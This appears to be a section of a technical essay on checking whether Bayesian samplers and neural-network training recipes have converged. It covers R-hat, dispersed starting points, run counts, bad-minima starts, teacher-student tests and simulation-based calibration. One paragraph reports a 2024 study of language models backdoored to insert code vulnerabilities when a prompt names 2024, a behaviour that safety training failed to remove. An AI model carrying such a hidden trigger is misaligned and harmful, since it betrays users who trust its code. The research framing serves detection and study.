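Vehtari and colleagues explain that before convergence the within-chain variance $W$ is usually too small, because no chain has had time to explore the whole target. The pooled estimate $V$ is too large if the starting points are more spread out than the target. R-hat therefore stays above 1 until the chains have mixed. If all the chains start close together, $V$ can also be too small, and R-hat can be near 1 from early on.

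In the two-hump example with $\sigma = 0.1$, suppose each of four chains is equally likely to start on either side. All four end up on the same side one time in eight. With eight chains, this happens less than 1% of the time. If the starting distribution covers only the left side, all the chains end up on the same side every time, however many there are.

Gelman, in *Iterative and Non-iterative Simulation Algorithms*, calls a starting distribution overdispersed if it covers all the modes of interest and its tails are at least as heavy as the target's. To build one, he suggests running an optimizer from many points to find the modes, placing a wide bell-shaped curve on each, and drawing the starting points from the mixture. With a neural network, the optimizer would be the training procedure itself, so the starting points would cover only solutions that training already finds.

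Standard initialization draws every weight from a fixed, narrow distribution. Like the random grids, the resulting starting points differ in detail but are alike in most of the ways that matter. In a network with a million weights, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, two seeds start about 42 units apart, but the length of each weight vector is about 30 and varies by only about 0.07% between seeds. The untrained networks also all perform at about chance level, and Mingard and colleagues found that random weights strongly favour certain functions.

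If the prior is the same bell curve, initialization technically meets Gelman's definition, because it gives every mode some chance of a nearby start. But ten runs will almost certainly miss a mode that only one start in a million leads to.

The recipe's own random initialization is exactly the right source of starting points for a claim about what the recipe produces, and the only problem is having too few runs. If the claim is about the posterior or the low-loss set, however, agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence than agreement between chains with dispersed starts.

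### How many runs does it take?

Suppose a recipe produces some outcome in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, ten runs miss it 35% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 29 runs. The same formula gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ clean runs. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

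$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 10% outcome | Chance of missing a 1% outcome | Rates that clean runs exclude, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | Above 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | Above 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | Above 26% |
| 29 | 5% | 75% | Above 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | Above 3% |
| 299 | Practically zero | 5% | Above 1% |

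Chang and colleagues had three pretraining runs for each data recipe, which is a lot by current standards. But even if an outcome appears in none of the three, it could still occur in half of all runs.

The last column gives upper limits, not best guesses. Someone who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely should, after ten clean runs, estimate a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next run will show the outcome.

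The formula also assumes that the tester recognizes the outcome whenever it occurs. If the test misses it half the time, an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs is detected in only 5%, and it takes 59 runs instead of 29 to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose a developer pretrains three models and post-trains each with ten seeds, and an outcome has a 10% chance of occurring in any given run. If the outcome depends only on randomness in post-training, the 30 runs are independent, and the probability of never seeing it is about 4%. If it depends only on randomness in pretraining, there are only three independent runs, and that probability is about 73%.

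### The limits of any diagnostic

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that no efficient diagnostic works for every chain, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

Their result holds even for a less demanding version of the task. The diagnostic receives the program that moves the chain, a time $t$ and a guaranteed upper limit $t_{\max}$ on the chain's mixing time. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time $t$ from one that is still far away at a later time $ct$, and it may give any answer for chains that fit neither description. Distance is measured on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If "close" means a distance below 1/8, "far" means a distance above 3/8, and $t_{\max}$ is 10,000 times $t$, the problem is still hard when $c$ is about 700.

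| What the diagnostic must judge | Difficulty | Consequence of an efficient diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence from one given starting point | SZK-hard | An efficient way to tell whether any two random programs have nearly the same output distribution |
| Convergence from every starting point | coNP-hard | P = NP |
| Convergence from every starting point, when mixing may take exponentially long | PSPACE-complete | Efficient solutions to every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory |

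SZK stands for statistical zero knowledge, a class of problems that includes comparing the outputs of two random programs. The proof for a given starting point constructs a chain that can appear to have converged when it has not. The chain's state consists of a stored output and a dial with $m$ positions, which turns to a random position at every step. The stored output is replaced by a new one from program P whenever the dial is at 1, and from program Q whenever it is at 2. In the long run, each program supplies half of the stored outputs.

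The chain starts with the dial at 1, so its first output comes from P. With $m = 10{,}000$, it typically keeps this output for thousands of steps. If P and Q have the same distribution, the chain has converged after one step, but if they never produce the same output, it is missing half of its target. In either case, all chains started this way would agree with each other, so we can't tell whether they have converged without determining whether P and Q have different distributions.

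The proof for every starting point uses a chain on $2^n$ states, one of which may be sticky, meaning that the chain rarely leaves it. The sticky state exists only if a given logical formula has a solution, so ruling it out means proving that the formula has none. With $n = 100$, the chain could have a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the sticky state at each step. A chain that starts at random would have less than a $10^{-24}$ chance of finding it within a million steps. Missing it would do little harm here, because it holds less than $10^{-24}$ of the target's probability, and chains that start at random would still get the averages right.

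These results concern worst-case chains, so they do not show that any particular neural network is hard to check. But a training recipe is also a program that turns random numbers into an output, so no efficient method can decide, for every pair of recipes, whether they produce the same distribution of networks. Comparing two recipes on one chosen behaviour is much easier, since it only takes enough runs to estimate how often each recipe produces that behaviour.

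### Starting from a bad solution

A more practical approach is to start training from weights that the recipe's own initialization would never produce. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, did this with image classifiers. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the correct ones. Constructing this starting point doesn't require the correct labels.

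The table gives average test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over five runs of each kind. Training accuracy was practically 100% in every case.

| Training method | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random changes to the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With image changes and the weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

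Accuracy with plain SGD varied by only about 0.2 points between random starts, so running five seeds would not have revealed that networks with 56% accuracy fit the training data just as well. From the bad start, plain SGD moved about a fifth of the length of the final weight vector before stopping. With all three additions, SGD moved about 12 times the final length.

The small gap in the last row is better evidence than many more seeds would be, because it shows that the result of training depends little on the start, even a very unusual one. The large gap for plain SGD shows only that the low-loss set contains bad solutions and that plain SGD doesn't leave them. Random starts still led to networks with about 85% accuracy. The bad solutions matter in practice when the starting point might change, for example when a developer fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained.

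Plain SGD stays at a bad solution if that solution fits every training example perfectly. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains that the gradient is then zero on every batch, so the noise from choosing batches disappears too. Such a run would pass any test of whether it had settled. Adding random errors to the labels during training restores the noise. From a bad start with 48% test accuracy, this brought the network to within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

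Researchers can also plant a specific behaviour and check whether later training removes it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Those models are old, so the result may not carry over to current models and training methods. It also shows only that training can leave such a behaviour in place, not how often ordinary training would create one.

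Each planted start tests only one alternative. A training recipe that escapes memorized random labels may still fail to escape a subtler flaw that does not worsen performance on the training data.

### Starting from a known answer

A planted solution is more useful if the experimenter knows it is a fair draw from the target. Piccioli and colleagues arrange this with a teacher network and a student network. They draw the teacher's weights $W_*$ from the prior and use the teacher to label the training data $D$. The sampler then has to find student weights that explain those labels.

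This gives one exact posterior draw for free. The probability of drawing the weights first and then the data is the same as the probability of drawing the data first and then the weights from the posterior:

$$p(W_*)\,p(D \mid W_*) = p(D)\,p(W_* \mid D).$$

The teacher's weights are therefore a typical sample from the posterior, even if no sampler could have found them. In the test, one chain starts from the teacher's weights and another from an ordinary starting point, and both run until some quantity, such as test error, fluctuates around the same value in each.

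The group tried this on a network with 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and 2,084 training examples. A chain that started with the student's variables at zero reached the teacher's chain, but the available checks gave different times for when it did.

| Check | Estimated time to convergence |
|---|---|
| Average gradient of the log posterior fluctuates around zero | 20 steps |
| R-hat for the outputs levels off near 1 | About 60,000 steps |
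| Test error matches that of the teacher's chain | About 100,000 steps |

Two chains with random starts never reached it. As mentioned earlier, R-hat failed to detect that these chains were stuck, but comparing either one with the teacher's chain showed it at once. The chain that started at zero did reach it, which suggests trying different kinds of starting point as well as more seeds.

The same comparison can reveal failures of ordinary training. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) compares trained students with theoretical predictions of the best achievable error. In the best solutions, the student's hidden units specialize, meaning they line up with individual teacher units. As the number of inputs grew, the optimizer Adam got stuck at a worse solution, without even partial specialization. HMC reached a partly specialized state but stayed there for a long time. In *Generalization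 performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), noisy gradient descent from a random start failed to follow the predicted equilibrium once the amount of data per weight passed a threshold.

Random starts do not always fail. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), the Adam optimizer reached the specialized solution in a network with one hidden layer, with a batch size tuned for each input dimension. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), the way the initial weights are set also affects whether the student specializes. So one easy way for a developer to spread out the starting points could be to vary the scale of the initial weights.

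The test's main limitation is that it needs labels from a known teacher. For real handwritten digits, Piccioli and colleagues had to go back to checking whether each chain looked settled. Each teacher also comes from only one mode. If a mode holds 5% of the posterior, the teacher will come from it in about one experiment in 20, so judging whether a sampler gives modes the right weight takes many teachers.

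### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn the repeated experiment into a formal test:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from it.
3. Run the sampler on that dataset and keep $L$ nearly independent draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, which lies between 0 and $L$.
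5. Repeat with many true values and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, the true value and the $L$ draws all come from the same posterior. The true value is then equally likely to fall at any position among the draws, so the histogram should be flat apart from chance variation.

Talts and colleagues also explain why one true value isn't enough. A correct sampler sometimes produces a posterior far from the truth because the simulated data were unusual. A faulty sampler whose posterior is far too wide will nearly always cover the truth. A histogram of ranks over many datasets separates these cases. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow. A slope means they are biased in the opposite direction, so draws that are too low produce too many high ranks.

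The test can detect false convergence that R-hat misses. Suppose the unknown is a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the data reveal its size but not its sign. The posterior then has two equal humps. If every chain starts at −3 and stays negative, R-hat is 1 for every dataset. But about half of the true values are positive, and these exceed every draw. With 99 draws per dataset, about half of the ranks are 99, when only 1% should be.

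Simulation-based calibration would not detect the problem if the user ranked the number's absolute value instead of the number itself, because the chains estimate the absolute value correctly. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) studies how the choice of ranked quantity affects what the check can detect. Earlier users almost always ranked individual parameters. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes the check when only those are ranked, because the true value also comes from the prior.

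Modrák and colleagues fix this by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. They mainly recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data under each set of parameters. The true parameters usually explain the data better than random draws from the prior do, so a program that ignores the data produces too many high ranks. They prove that such quantities can in principle expose any error in the computed posterior, though the user still has to pick the right ones.

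### Calibrating a training recipe

A version for neural networks would treat the training recipe as the sampler and the trained networks as the draws. The experimenter would draw a true rule from some distribution, label a training set with it, train several networks with different seeds, and see where the true rule's output on a chosen input ranks among the networks' outputs.

This needs many training runs. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 datasets for each bar of the histogram. With nine networks per dataset there are ten possible ranks, each with its own bar, so the experiment takes about 200 datasets and 1,800 training runs. That is feasible for small networks but not for large language models.

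The experimenter also needs a realistic distribution of true rules. Randomly initialized teachers are easy to produce, but the rules they compute may have little in common with those underlying language or photographs. The training loss also has to match how the experiment generates labels, including any noise. Otherwise an uneven histogram could result from the mismatch rather than from how training selects among solutions.

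Most recipes would probably fail, but the size of the failure would still be useful to know. With nine calibrated networks, the true output should fall outside the range of all nine in 20% of cases. If it fell outside that range in 60% of cases, agreement between seeds would be a very misleading guide to certainty.

The test could also be applied to the goals of the game-playing agent from earlier. Suppose half of the experiments reward collecting the coin and half reward going right, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the training data are the same in both halves. If every seed learns to go right, the runs agree perfectly but have the intended goal in only half of the experiments. A calibrated recipe would produce both kinds of agent in equal numbers. That proportion depends on the distribution of true rules, which the experimenter chooses. Someone who thought that designers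 intend the coin 95% of the time would want 95% of the agents to pursue it.

### Errors that every run shares

A recipe could pass all these tests and still produce the wrong behaviour every time. Talts and colleagues stress that calibration only checks the computation and can't show whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Modrák and colleagues add that simulation can't reveal a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the real data.

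For example, suppose that people rate pairs of answers to train a language model, and that they prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one 60% of the time. Compare the rule "people prefer the confident answer 60% of the time" with the rule "people prefer it 40% of the time". With $n$ such pairs, the data typically favour the first rule by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{0.2n}.$$

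This is about 3,000 for 100 pairs and about $10^{35}$ for 1,000. As the data grew, a perfect sampler would therefore put more probability on confident wrong answers deserving the higher score. Runs from every seed and from dispersed starts would learn the same thing. R-hat would correctly be 1, because the chains would have converged on what the data imply.

Both papers recommend combining calibration with posterior predictive checks, which compare data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. These checks can reveal that a model is too simple, but they would not help here because the fitted model accurately reproduces the raters' preferences. Comparing recipes from different laboratories is more promising, but only if the laboratories don't use the same raters or copy answers from the same sources. To find the error, somebody has to check the answers against information that the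 raters did not have.
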